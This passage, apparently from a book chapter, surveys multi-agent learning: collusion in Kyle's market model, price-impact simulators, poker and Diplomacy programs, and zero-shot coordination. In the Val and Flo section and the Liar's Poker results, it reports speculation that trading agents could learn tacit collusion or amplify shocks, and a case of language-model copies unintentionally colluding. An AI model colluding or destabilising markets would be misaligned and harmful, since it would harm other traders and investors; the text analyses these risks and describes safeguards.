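$$\pi_i=\beta_i\bigl(1-\lambda(\beta_1+\beta_2)\bigr)$$

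Each trader's orders therefore worsen the price for the other. The best reply to a rival with intensity $\beta_j$ is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1-\lambda\beta_j}{2\lambda}$$

At the Nash equilibrium both traders follow this rule, so each trades with intensity $1/(3\lambda)$. The market makers' condition then gives $\lambda=\sqrt{2}/3$, or about 0.471, and an intensity of 0.71. In a cartel that maximises joint profit at this price impact, each trader would use an intensity of $1/(4\lambda)$, or 0.53. If one trader keeps to 0.53, the other earns the most by raising its intensity to 0.80.

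The table gives average profits per round. In the first three rows $\lambda$ stays at 0.471, and in the last row the market maker has adjusted it to the cartel's behaviour. The first row adds up to 0.001 instead of zero because of rounding.

| Informed traders' behaviour | Intensities | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Noise traders | Market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 | −0.471 | 0 |
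| Cartel | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 | −0.471 | −0.059 |
| Trader 1 breaks the cartel | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 | −0.471 | −0.026 |
| Cartel after $\lambda$ rises to 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose the traders can choose only 0.53 or 0.71. If its partner chooses 0.53, a trader earns 0.295 by choosing 0.71 and 0.265 by choosing 0.53. If its partner chooses 0.71, it earns 0.236 by choosing 0.71 and 0.221 by choosing 0.53. So both choose 0.71 and earn 0.236 each, although each would have earned 0.265 if both had chosen 0.53.

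Profits and losses across the whole market still add up to zero, because the rest of the market absorbs whatever the two traders gain or lose together, like the dummy player in the drivers' game. So the market's total profit doesn't show whether some of its traders would gain from cooperating.

If $\lambda$ is fixed, the market maker pays for the cartel, because the noise traders lose $\lambda\sigma_u^2$ on average whatever the informed traders do. But a market maker that lost 0.059 every round would have a reason to change its prices. Once the informed traders order less for any given value, an order of a given size implies a larger value, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.5. The cartel's best response is to cut its intensity slightly further, to 0.50 each. The market maker then breaks even and the noise traders pay for the cartel instead, as their average loss rises from 0.471 to 0.500. The cartel's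 profits are now 6% above the Nash level, compared with 12.5% when $\lambda$ was fixed.

If the same traders meet round after round, they can protect a cartel by threatening to return to Nash play for good once anyone cheats. Tran and Yu calculate that this threat is enough if each trader values a unit of profit in the next round at more than 0.529 of a unit now, provided everyone can see everyone's orders. Cheating is hard to spot when traders see only the total, because when $v$ is one standard deviation from its mean, breaking the cartel changes total orders by only 0.27 of a standard deviation of the noise. A trader who punished every suspicious total would often be reacting to noise trades when nobody had cheated. Green, in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, shows that with many firms, each is too hard to observe for this kind of collusion to last unless information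 is extraordinarily precise. Researchers have since put learning programs into Kyle's market to see whether they hold back anyway.

### When a trader can ignore the others

Unlike Kyle's informed trader, most people who trade are price takers, so the market does not noticeably react to their trades. They may need a forecast and a plan for bad outcomes, but they have no use for bluffing or an equilibrium strategy. A program that trades for them could learn from historical prices alone, and the argument about multiplayer games would not apply to it.

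Economic theory gives this view some support. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied how much a consumer could gain by misstating their demand to move the price in their favour. A consumer can usually gain something, but the gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, if the growth comes from adding copies of the same population or if the growing economies approach one where the equilibrium price changes continuously. The second condition rules out markets where a tiny change in demand can make the price jump.

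Private information makes price taking harder to justify, since a trader who knows something can move the price by revealing it. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* finds that this is a problem when only a few producers have private information, and that it too shrinks as copies of the economy are added. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish applied similar reasoning to auction design. In a large auction where all winners pay the same market-clearing price, bidding your true value is close to the best you can do, but if winners pay their own bids, they have a reason to bid low however many others take part.

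Markets can work well even when nobody in them thinks strategically. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, restricted only by a rule against making a losing trade. Together, they captured nearly as much of the available gains from trade as human traders did. But this result is about total gains, and it doesn't imply that an individual trader would do well by bidding at random against people who don't.

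The Kyle model shows that the number of participants is not enough to tell whether a trader can ignore its own effect on the price. With $n$ informed traders at equilibrium, their orders together move the price $n/(n+1)$ of the way to the true value $v$. With 100 of them, the price gets within about 1% of $v$, and each trader earns only 0.001 per round. But a trader who doubled its order would push the price the rest of the way and lose its entire profit, exactly as it would with one rival. Competition makes each trader's profit tiny, but the trader's own effect on the price is still large compared with that profit. This is consistent with Postlewaite and Roberts, whose result is about the absolute gain from acting strategically. A fund that makes thin margins on very large orders also has to consider how large its effect is relative to its profit.

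The better test is therefore price impact: how far a trader's own orders move the price, compared with the profit it expects. In real markets, impact grows more slowly than in Kyle's straight-line rule. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give the usual empirical formula, known as the square-root law:

$$I(Q)=\sigma\,Y\sqrt{Q/V}$$

Here $Q$ is the size of the whole order, $V$ is the day's trading volume, $\sigma$ is the typical daily price movement and $Y$ is a constant of about 0.5. For a share that typically moves 2% in a day and has a daily trading volume of £100 million, an order for £10,000 moves the price by about 0.01%, and an order for £1 million moves it by about 0.1%. If both buyers expect the share to rise by 0.2%, the small buyer can safely ignore its own impact, but the large buyer may lose much of its profit to it.

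Herding can give many small orders the effect of one large order. If 100,000 users of the same program each put £100 into the share on the same day, and the market responds as it would to a single order for £10 million, the price moves by about 0.3%. The program's developer is therefore not a price taker, even though each user is, because the users' combined orders move the price.

Price impact doesn't capture every kind of competition. When news changes an asset's value, market makers' old offers become bargains, and the first trader to reach the exchange gets them. Aldridge describes the resulting race for speed, first analysed by Budish and colleagues, as another prisoner's dilemma. A firm that stays slow while its rival invests in speed loses money on its outdated offers, so both invest, and the cost of speed uses up the profits. Investors pay for this through wider gaps between buying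 and selling prices. High-frequency traders usually trade in small sizes, as Harris notes, so a firm could have little price impact and still need to know what its rivals will do.

Small traders are also at a disadvantage when others are better informed. Harris explains that when small traders offer to buy at a fixed price, their orders tend to go through when better-informed traders want to sell and to go unfilled when better-informed traders are buying too. This happens even if no one reacts to the small trader, so a program that learned from past prices and assumed that all its offers would be accepted would still overestimate its profits.

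### Why past prices cannot replace a simulator

A Go program can see exactly what position any move leads to, because the rules of Go perfectly simulate the board. The rules don't specify the opponent's replies, but self-play provides a stand-in, and the minimax theorem gives a reason to trust it. A developer of a trading program can likewise copy an exchange's exact rules for matching orders, but not the other traders. Self-play between copies of the program won't produce traders with outside reasons to trade, such as a farmer who needs to sell wheat.

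Developers usually replay a past day's orders and let their program trade as if it had been there. This is called backtesting or market replay. However, the other traders in the recording can't react to the program's orders. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, warn that a learning program may learn to exploit price patterns that would not exist if the market could respond.

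They compared how a single large order moved the price in a replay of real order data and in a market of simulated traders. The replay covered one hour and contained 86,615 events. Buying twice as many shares as were on offer at the best price made the price jump, then drift back towards its recorded path. In the simulated market, 100 simple traders placed partly random orders but took account of current prices and their own holdings. There the price settled at a new level. A trader deciding how fast to sell a large holding could draw opposite lessons from the two.

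Balch and colleagues could not establish which was more realistic, although lasting effects fitted existing models of price impact better. A live experiment could not settle the question for any single order either, because, as they write, "We can never know how the market would have proceeded" without that order. A firm with records of thousands of its own orders can estimate the average response, and researchers found the square-root law in data of this kind. Averages are less useful for predicting how particular rivals would react to a strategy they have never seen.

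Replay is a reasonable approximation for a price taker, but it becomes less accurate as orders get larger. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests a program that trades S&P 500 futures in a simulator that fills its orders as though they had no effect on anyone else. It describes this assumption as mild when the program accounts for 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) notes that ignoring the effect of the user's own orders makes profits look too high and risks too low. It adds a feedback mechanism to an older statistical model, so that the simulated price rises during a large purchase and partly falls back afterwards, as real prices do.

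A newer approach trains a neural network to generate the stream of orders, predicting each message from those before it, as an LLM predicts text. Such a network could in principle react to a trader's orders in ways nobody programmed. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five of these generators on five US shares. They inserted 100 buy or sell orders into the simulated market, spaced so that they made up 10% of the market orders. In a control run, the simulator filled the same orders but left them out of the network's input. The price moved at least three times as far when the input included the orders, so most of the movement came from the network's reaction.

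That reaction was wrong in both size and shape. Price impact should grow roughly with the square root of order size, an exponent of 0.5, but the generators' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. For the chip company AMD, the measured strength of the response was four to seventeen times the real-world figure. Real prices fall back to about two-thirds of their peak impact soon after a large order ends, but none of the generators showed a credible fall. Some of the generators that produced more realistic-looking data were further from the square-root law. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that current generators are unsuitable for training programs that carry out large orders, because a program could learn to trade in ways that would do badly in a real market.

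They suspect the networks' memory is too short to retain the price from before the order began. If so, a longer memory might fix much of the problem, but the models they tested with a somewhat longer memory did no better.

### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall, the Bank of England policymaker who warned about colluding trading agents, had earlier imagined two trading programs, Val and Flo, in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Val estimates what an asset is worth, buys when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive. Flo predicts what other traders are about to do. If an asset is already cheap but a large fund will soon have to sell more of it, Val buys and Flo sells, and Flo's selling pushes the price further below the asset's value.

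Val could learn mostly from historical prices and economic data, as though the market were an environment without opponents. Hall worries that if this worked, investors would move their money to Val, human competitors would leave, and firms would converge on whichever model performed best. With so much money in one strategy, they would need to borrow more to keep up their returns, and a shock the model had not predicted would hit them all at once. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel Prize winners among its founders that almost collapsed in 1998. A program like Val might start as a price taker but begin to move prices as its success attracted more money.

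Flo would learn alongside other learning agents, so it would treat trading as a game from the start. It might discover, without being told to collude, that holding back is profitable as long as the others do the same, which is how the cartel in Kyle's market works. It might also discover that it profits most in unstable markets, and then act to make shocks worse. Hall points out that this incentive could stay hidden on normal days. Human traders have the same temptation, and regulators restrain them with rules against market abuse.

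Hall presented all this as a thought experiment about future systems, not a description of markets at the time. He acknowledged that the division between the two programs is artificial, because real traders combine both approaches. The weakest claim is that firms would converge on similar models. Hall called it an intuition and accepted that programs with different data and time horizons might be as diverse as the people they replaced. The fear that programs would amplify price moves is better supported, because high-frequency firms have already done this in flash crashes.

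His proposed safeguards include limits on losses, a human able to switch the program off, and training that incorporates the regulator's rule book. He also wanted firms to test trading programs in simulated markets with many agents and look for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. Such a test would be most useful for Flo, but it needs simulated traders who respond to Flo's orders as real ones would, and the generators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested two years later could not yet respond that way.

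## How game-playing systems fared with more than two players

Since 2019, researchers have built strong programs for several games with three to seven players, where the minimax theorem no longer guarantees that a strategy learned by self-play will work against other players. The results vary a lot between games. A program trained by self-play without human data beat professionals at six-player poker. A program trained with a related method beat top players at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly among human-like players in the full seven-player game.

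### A value for each player

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a single number, the value, which estimates how well the game will turn out for the player to move. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result so far of move $a$ in position $s$, $P$ is the network's probability for that move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant that controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the network's value for that position to update every $Q$ along the path. With two players, one number is enough because a position worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other, so the program flips the sign at each step.

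With three players, a position that is bad for one could be good for either of the others, so negating one player's value doesn't give the values of the other two. Petosa and Balch replaced the single value with a vector that has one entry per player, such as (0.7, −0.4, −0.9). The search then judges each player's moves by that player's entry. Earlier researchers had used such vectors in tree search, and Petosa and Balch extended them to the neural network. The entries don't have to add up to zero. In their games, the winner scores 1 and each of the two losers scores −1.

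Even with the vector, a player who is certain to lose scores −1 whichever rival wins, so the search has no basis for predicting which rival that player will help.

Petosa and Balch tested the method on their three-player versions of tic-tac-toe and Connect 4, where three in a row wins. At tic-tac-toe, the program searched 50 continuations per move and played at least as well as a plain tree search with 3,000. Four graduate students each played six games of each type against two copies of the program, which won 14 games and tied 10 at tic-tac-toe, and won 19 and lost 5 at Connect 4.

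The Connect 4 result is weak evidence that the program played better than its opponents. The program held two of the three seats, so if all the players had been equally skilled, it would have won about 16 of the 24 games on average, and 19 or more about one time in seven. The tic-tac-toe result is stronger evidence, since equally skilled students would have lost all 14 decided games only about 0.3% of the time. But the two copies of the program had learned by playing with each other, and the student had not trained with them. Playing one copy against two people would have been a harder test of how well the program handles unfamiliar opponents.

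These games are very different from equity trading. Everyone sees the whole board, nothing is random, and a game ends after at most 15 or 42 moves. The method also needs a perfect simulator, which trading programs lack. Petosa and Balch left games with hidden information, chance or payoffs that don't sum to zero for future work.

### How Pluribus plays poker

Poker has hidden information and chance. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker*, 2019). Its successor, Pluribus, plays the six-player game.

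In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four betting rounds. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise. The best five-card hand wins the pot, unless everyone but one player has already folded. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe how Pluribus chooses its actions:

1. It simplifies the game. The rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considers between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. It also groups similar hands, so it may treat a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight as the same.
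2. It computes a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, through self-play. Six copies start by playing at random. After each practice hand, the program goes back through one copy's decisions and works out what the alternatives would have earned, which it can do because it knows how the other copies would have responded. Actions that would have earned more become more likely. This is a form of counterfactual regret minimization.
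3. During a real game, it uses the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. After that, it computes a finer strategy for the situation it is in, usually looking ahead only part of the way when several players remain.
4. Where the look-ahead stops, it assumes that each remaining player, including itself, can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand.
5. It works out what it would do with every private hand it could be holding, and then plays the action for the hand it has.

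The fourth step solves a problem that doesn't arise in chess. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors by looking one move ahead and assuming its opponent is equally likely to choose each move. Rock, paper and scissors then all seem to be worth zero, so the program might play rock every time. A real opponent would switch to paper, and a program that allows for this will mix its choices.

The four strategies in Pluribus are the blueprint and three variations that favour folding, calling or raising. Each variation multiplies the probability of one kind of action by five, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time in some situation, calls 50% and raises 30%, the variation that favours folding does so about 56% of the time. A real opponent has far more than four strategies, but these crude alternatives are enough to exploit an unbalanced strategy.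 Brown and Sandholm estimate that limiting the look-ahead in this way cut the computing power and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000.

The last step keeps the program's bets from revealing its cards. If it made big bets only with its best hands, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet big. By planning for all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards at once, it can mix bluffs with strong hands in suitable proportions. To estimate what its opponents hold, it assumes that they have played as it would have in their position. This assumption has no theoretical guarantee even with two players, and it can fail badly against people who play differently, but it works well in practice.

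Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors during games, while AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol.

### The match against professionals

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played against a single copy of Pluribus, five at a time. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to their results. Each kept the same alias throughout, so players could study one another's habits without knowing one another's identities. Brown and Sandholm didn't hide which player was Pluribus.

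Luck dominates poker results over a few thousand hands, so Brown and Sandholm corrected for it. For example, if Pluribus received unusually good cards, they subtracted an estimate of what those cards were worth. After this correction, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The big blind was a forced bet of 100 chips in this match, so Pluribus won about five chips per hand.

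That is a high win rate at this level, but it is less certain than the word "superhuman" suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 thousandths of a big blind. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was ahead (a one-sided test) and got a p-value of 0.028. In a two-sided test, the result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

In a second experiment, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, later added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost 5 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 10, which is consistent with equal skill. There is good evidence that Pluribus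 was better than a typical top professional in 2019, but weaker evidence that it was better than all of them.

### Why it won without a guarantee

With six players, counterfactual regret minimization is no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, though it still eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what sensible opponents do. Brown and Sandholm wanted Pluribus to beat strong humans consistently. They didn't try to show that it had reached an equilibrium, or that reaching one would be worthwhile, since players can lose when they follow different equilibria.

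Some features of poker probably helped. Facebook AI points out that poker players have few opportunities to communicate or collude, and warns that the approach may not work in every multi-agent setting. Two players could have taken money from a third by sharing information about their cards or avoiding betting against each other, but the match organisers asked the professionals not to collude, as the rules of poker require. Anthony and colleagues also noted that good six-player strategies fold most hands at the first decision, which leaves many hands to just two players.

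Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, so a player who found a weakness could have kept using it. Its steady winnings over the 12 days suggest that nobody did. This evidence is limited by the length of the contest, since the professionals played between 488 and 9,121 hands each, and most played fewer than 5,000. Pluribus could still be highly exploitable, as Shmakov and colleagues worry, because people may not find a strategy's weakness in a few thousand hands.

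### Diplomacy from scratch

After Pluribus, Brown told Scientific American in *Humans Fold* that he and his colleagues would "close the books on poker" and look beyond it. He then worked on a series of Diplomacy programs at Facebook, later Meta. The programs' methods grew out of the poker work, so comparing the two games is unusually informative.

In Diplomacy, seven players start with three or four units each on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including a rival's. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

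If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule divides one point in proportion to the square of each player's supply centres:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

For example, if the game ends with one player on 10 centres and three others on 8 each, the leader gets 34% of the point and the others get 22% each. The scores always add up to one, which makes Diplomacy a fixed-total game like poker, and an equal share among the seven players is 14.3%.

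In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA, a program that learned through self-play without any human games. A Diplomacy player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a single turn, far too many to compare. DORA therefore uses one network to propose promising orders for every player and another to estimate the value of the resulting positions. An algorithm based on regret then finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and the program trains both networks on the result. It finds new orders by making small changes to good ones, altering a few neighbouring units at a time.

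DORA's first test was a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which keeps the full game's map and rules. Top human players could practise against the program as much as they liked before 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria, and its average score over both sides was 78% after a correction for luck. However, a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time.

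The results were different in the seven-player game. The table shows how one copy of a program scored among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
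| A program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| A program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA got less than an equal share among SearchBots, but it wasn't simply a weak player, because a lone SearchBot did terribly among six DORAs. The two DORA programs used the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each did badly among copies of the other, so neither could have been much stronger than the other in every setting.

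Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate training runs probably settled on different equilibria. For example, two players who would both gain from attacking a third must choose which of them attacks and which supports, and the support order must match the attack exactly. Either arrangement works if both players expect it. A player that learned one arrangement will waste its moves among players who use the other, however well it plans.

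### Staying close to human play

The obvious remedy was to start training from human games, but that was not enough. The program could still drift away from human habits as it practised against itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept a penalty for unusual play throughout training. Each player in their system maximises

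$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Here $u(\pi)$ is the expected score from policy $\pi$, and $\tau$ is a policy that imitates human players. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an action $a$ has expected score $Q(a)$ against what the others do, the best policy chooses it with probability proportional to

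$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B would earn an extra 0.1 of the point. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of about 23%. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the probability is more than 99.9%. A large advantage can thus overcome habit. Two equally good conventions, however, stay roughly as common as they are among people, so the penalty keeps the program from drifting to an arrangement that no human uses.

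The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, some of which imitate human habits closely while others play mostly to win. It uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves, so it can exploit the roughly human behaviour it predicts from the others.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and program, that played at least five games, and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the country each player was given.

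| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for straying from human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a lower minimum penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to an imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA in the tournament. The results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Diplodocus outscored BRBot much more clearly in games among programs, where its two versions scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. In those games, a program that began with human play and then trained without a penalty scored only 15%.

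Three expert players also judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. All three rated a Diplodocus version as the strongest, and all three named a Diplodocus version as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

Full Diplomacy allows private conversations, and players can lie in them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which plays this version. Its planning component learned through self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. It predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, chooses Cicero's move, and picks a plan for Cicero and the player it is talking to. A language model trained on human games turns the plan into a message, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would harm Cicero's position.

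Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Training it from scratch through self-play would not have worked, because nothing in self-play leads programs to develop English as their shared language.

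*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later assessment of Cicero, confirmed that the system could win most games but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists consistency between words and actions among the skills a true master would need. Good tactics can apparently make up for weak diplomacy, so even a win in a seven-player negotiation game is an imperfect measure of negotiating skill.

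### Liar's Poker and newer results

If Pluribus succeeded partly because most players fold, a game where everyone stays in should be a harder test. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) uses Liar's Poker, a bluffing game that Wall Street traders played for high stakes in the 1980s. Each player holds a private string of digits, traditionally a dollar bill's serial number. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all the strings, such as "four 2s", and each must raise the bid or challenge it. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder can let the bid stand or raise it once. If the final bid is right, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent, and otherwise pays one unit to each.

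The program, Solly, learned through self-play on a smaller version of the game, in which each player has three digits, all between 1 and 3. Solly's algorithm came from a program for the two-player board game Stratego, and the algorithm's guarantees do not extend to three players. The human opponents came from a group of seven veterans of the game, including Victor Haghani, a co-founder of Long-Term Capital Management.

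In 100 three-player hands against two of these experts at a time, Solly won 54%. Both challengers win when a bid fails, so one-third is not the right baseline for that figure. Money is a better measure, and Solly gained 0.17 units per hand (standard error 0.15, p = 0.27). That is consistent with Solly being as good as the experts, but 100 hands are too few to show that it was better or to rule out that it was somewhat worse.

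Dewey and colleagues also trained programs specifically to beat Solly. These programs won about 0.25 units per hand against two copies of Solly, compared with the 2 units they would earn by winning every hand with a successful bid. A better-trained opponent might win more, so 0.25 is a lower limit on how exploitable Solly is.

At a table with Solly and two copies of o3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, one copy gained 15 units per 100 hands, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Both copies bid according to their cards and rarely allowed for bluffing, so each bid revealed a lot about the bidder's hand to the other copy. Dewey and colleagues call this a subtle form of collusion, though nobody intended it. The winning copy gained mostly at the other copy's expense, and Solly's loss was small enough that it could have been bad luck.

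Traders believe that Liar's Poker teaches skills useful in auctions for bonds, electricity and radio spectrum. The experiment did not test whether Solly's skill would carry over to those auctions.

Self-play training now takes much less computation for complicated two-player games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics chips, with no human data and no reward except for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, but only in one-on-one games. Even in poker, where programs succeeded at multiplayer games several years ago, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) tests programs in two-player matches. Other papers have begun to test language models in games with more players, with two to seven in *Poker Arena* (2026)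 and six in *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026).

### What separates poker from Diplomacy

Neither the number of players nor the payoffs explain the difference between Pluribus and DORA, since the games had six and seven players and the payoffs have a fixed total in both. Diplomacy's enormous number of possible moves doesn't explain it either, because DORA beat top players in the two-player version, which has the same map and rules.

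The absence of communication in poker helped Pluribus, but it also only partly explains the result, because DORA had trouble in a version of Diplomacy that bans all talk. Poker players don't need to coordinate their moves. A raise takes effect whether or not anyone expected it, and no opponent can strengthen your hand. In Diplomacy, an attack supported by another player works only if both players independently write orders that fit together, so a strategy's success depends on how well it fits other people's habits.

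That would also explain why human data mattered in Diplomacy but not in poker. Pluribus could learn to bet well by itself, and it made some kinds of bet far more often than professionals did. An unusual bet can surprise opponents and still make money, but an unusual support order in Diplomacy usually fails because the intended partner doesn't make the matching move.

The organisers of the poker match forbade alliances, while Diplomacy is designed to require them, so we can't tell from these experiments how Pluribus would have done against professionals who were free to team up. Its developers also didn't report a match between Pluribus programs from separate training runs, the test that most clearly exposed DORA's problem. MacQueen and Wright's results for three-player Leduc poker suggest that such programs would still play well against one another, but Leduc is a much smaller game.

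A small order on an anonymous exchange is more like a poker bet than a support order in Diplomacy, because the two traders don't need a shared plan. Negotiation and merging into busy traffic depend much more on what others expect, so a program that learned them entirely by self-play could run into DORA's problem. Even for trading, a poker match that bans collusion is little evidence of how programs would behave if they met every day and could learn to limit their trading together, as the informed traders in Kyle's market might.

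## Agents trained with copies of themselves meeting strangers

Self-play can be unreliable whether a game has many players or only two. DORA did badly among unfamiliar players in seven-player Diplomacy. In two-player settings, agents with the same goal may be unable to work together if they trained separately, and even superhuman Go programs lose to opponents that amateurs can beat.

### How a private convention forms

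*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two players who can't communicate. Each chooses one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point, or 0.9 if it's the tenth lever. If they choose different levers, they score nothing.

A program that practises with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1 point, perhaps the fourth, and earns the point every time. A program from another training run might settle on the seventh, and the two would earn nothing together. Strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, the only one that stands out, but self-play never leads programs to it because the other levers pay more.

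Every matching pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, so this is the equilibrium selection problem again, now with two players and no conflict between them. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a new partner without having practiced together.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why the problem didn't show up in chess and Go. A program that plans for the best possible opponent can only gain from a human's mistakes, but in a cooperative game, where it plans for the best possible partner, those mistakes reduce its reward. In their small example, the program plans for a reward of 8 but gets 1 because the human doesn't make the matching choice.

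### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. In some of the five kitchens, the cooks easily got in each other's way, and in one, neither could make and serve a soup alone.

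The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a simple imitation of human play on each half. They used one imitation as a training partner and held the other back as a test partner. They then compared agents trained by self-play, in a population of other agents, and with the imitation of human play.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agents trained with a model of human play did much better. The test partner's clumsiness explains only part of the self-play agents' lower scores with it, because an agent trained directly with that partner did far better.

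Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, their advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In some kitchens, they and their human partners outscored pairs of people.

The gap was smaller with real people than with the imitation, probably because people adapted. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In a cramped kitchen, people learned to stay out of a corner that the agent kept using.

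The human data may not explain all of the improvement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that any erratic partner might have helped by exposing the agents to more situations. They thought this unlikely because training in a population didn't help, but they suggested testing it by training a single agent on many different kitchens.

### Cross-play and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained agents several times with the same method, then paired agents from different runs. This test, called cross-play, is cheaper than recruiting people. If the agents can't work with each other, they are unlikely to work with people.

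The main test was the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give hints about colour or number and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. A hint can carry more than its literal meaning if the players share a code. In one pair of self-play agents, one used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card".

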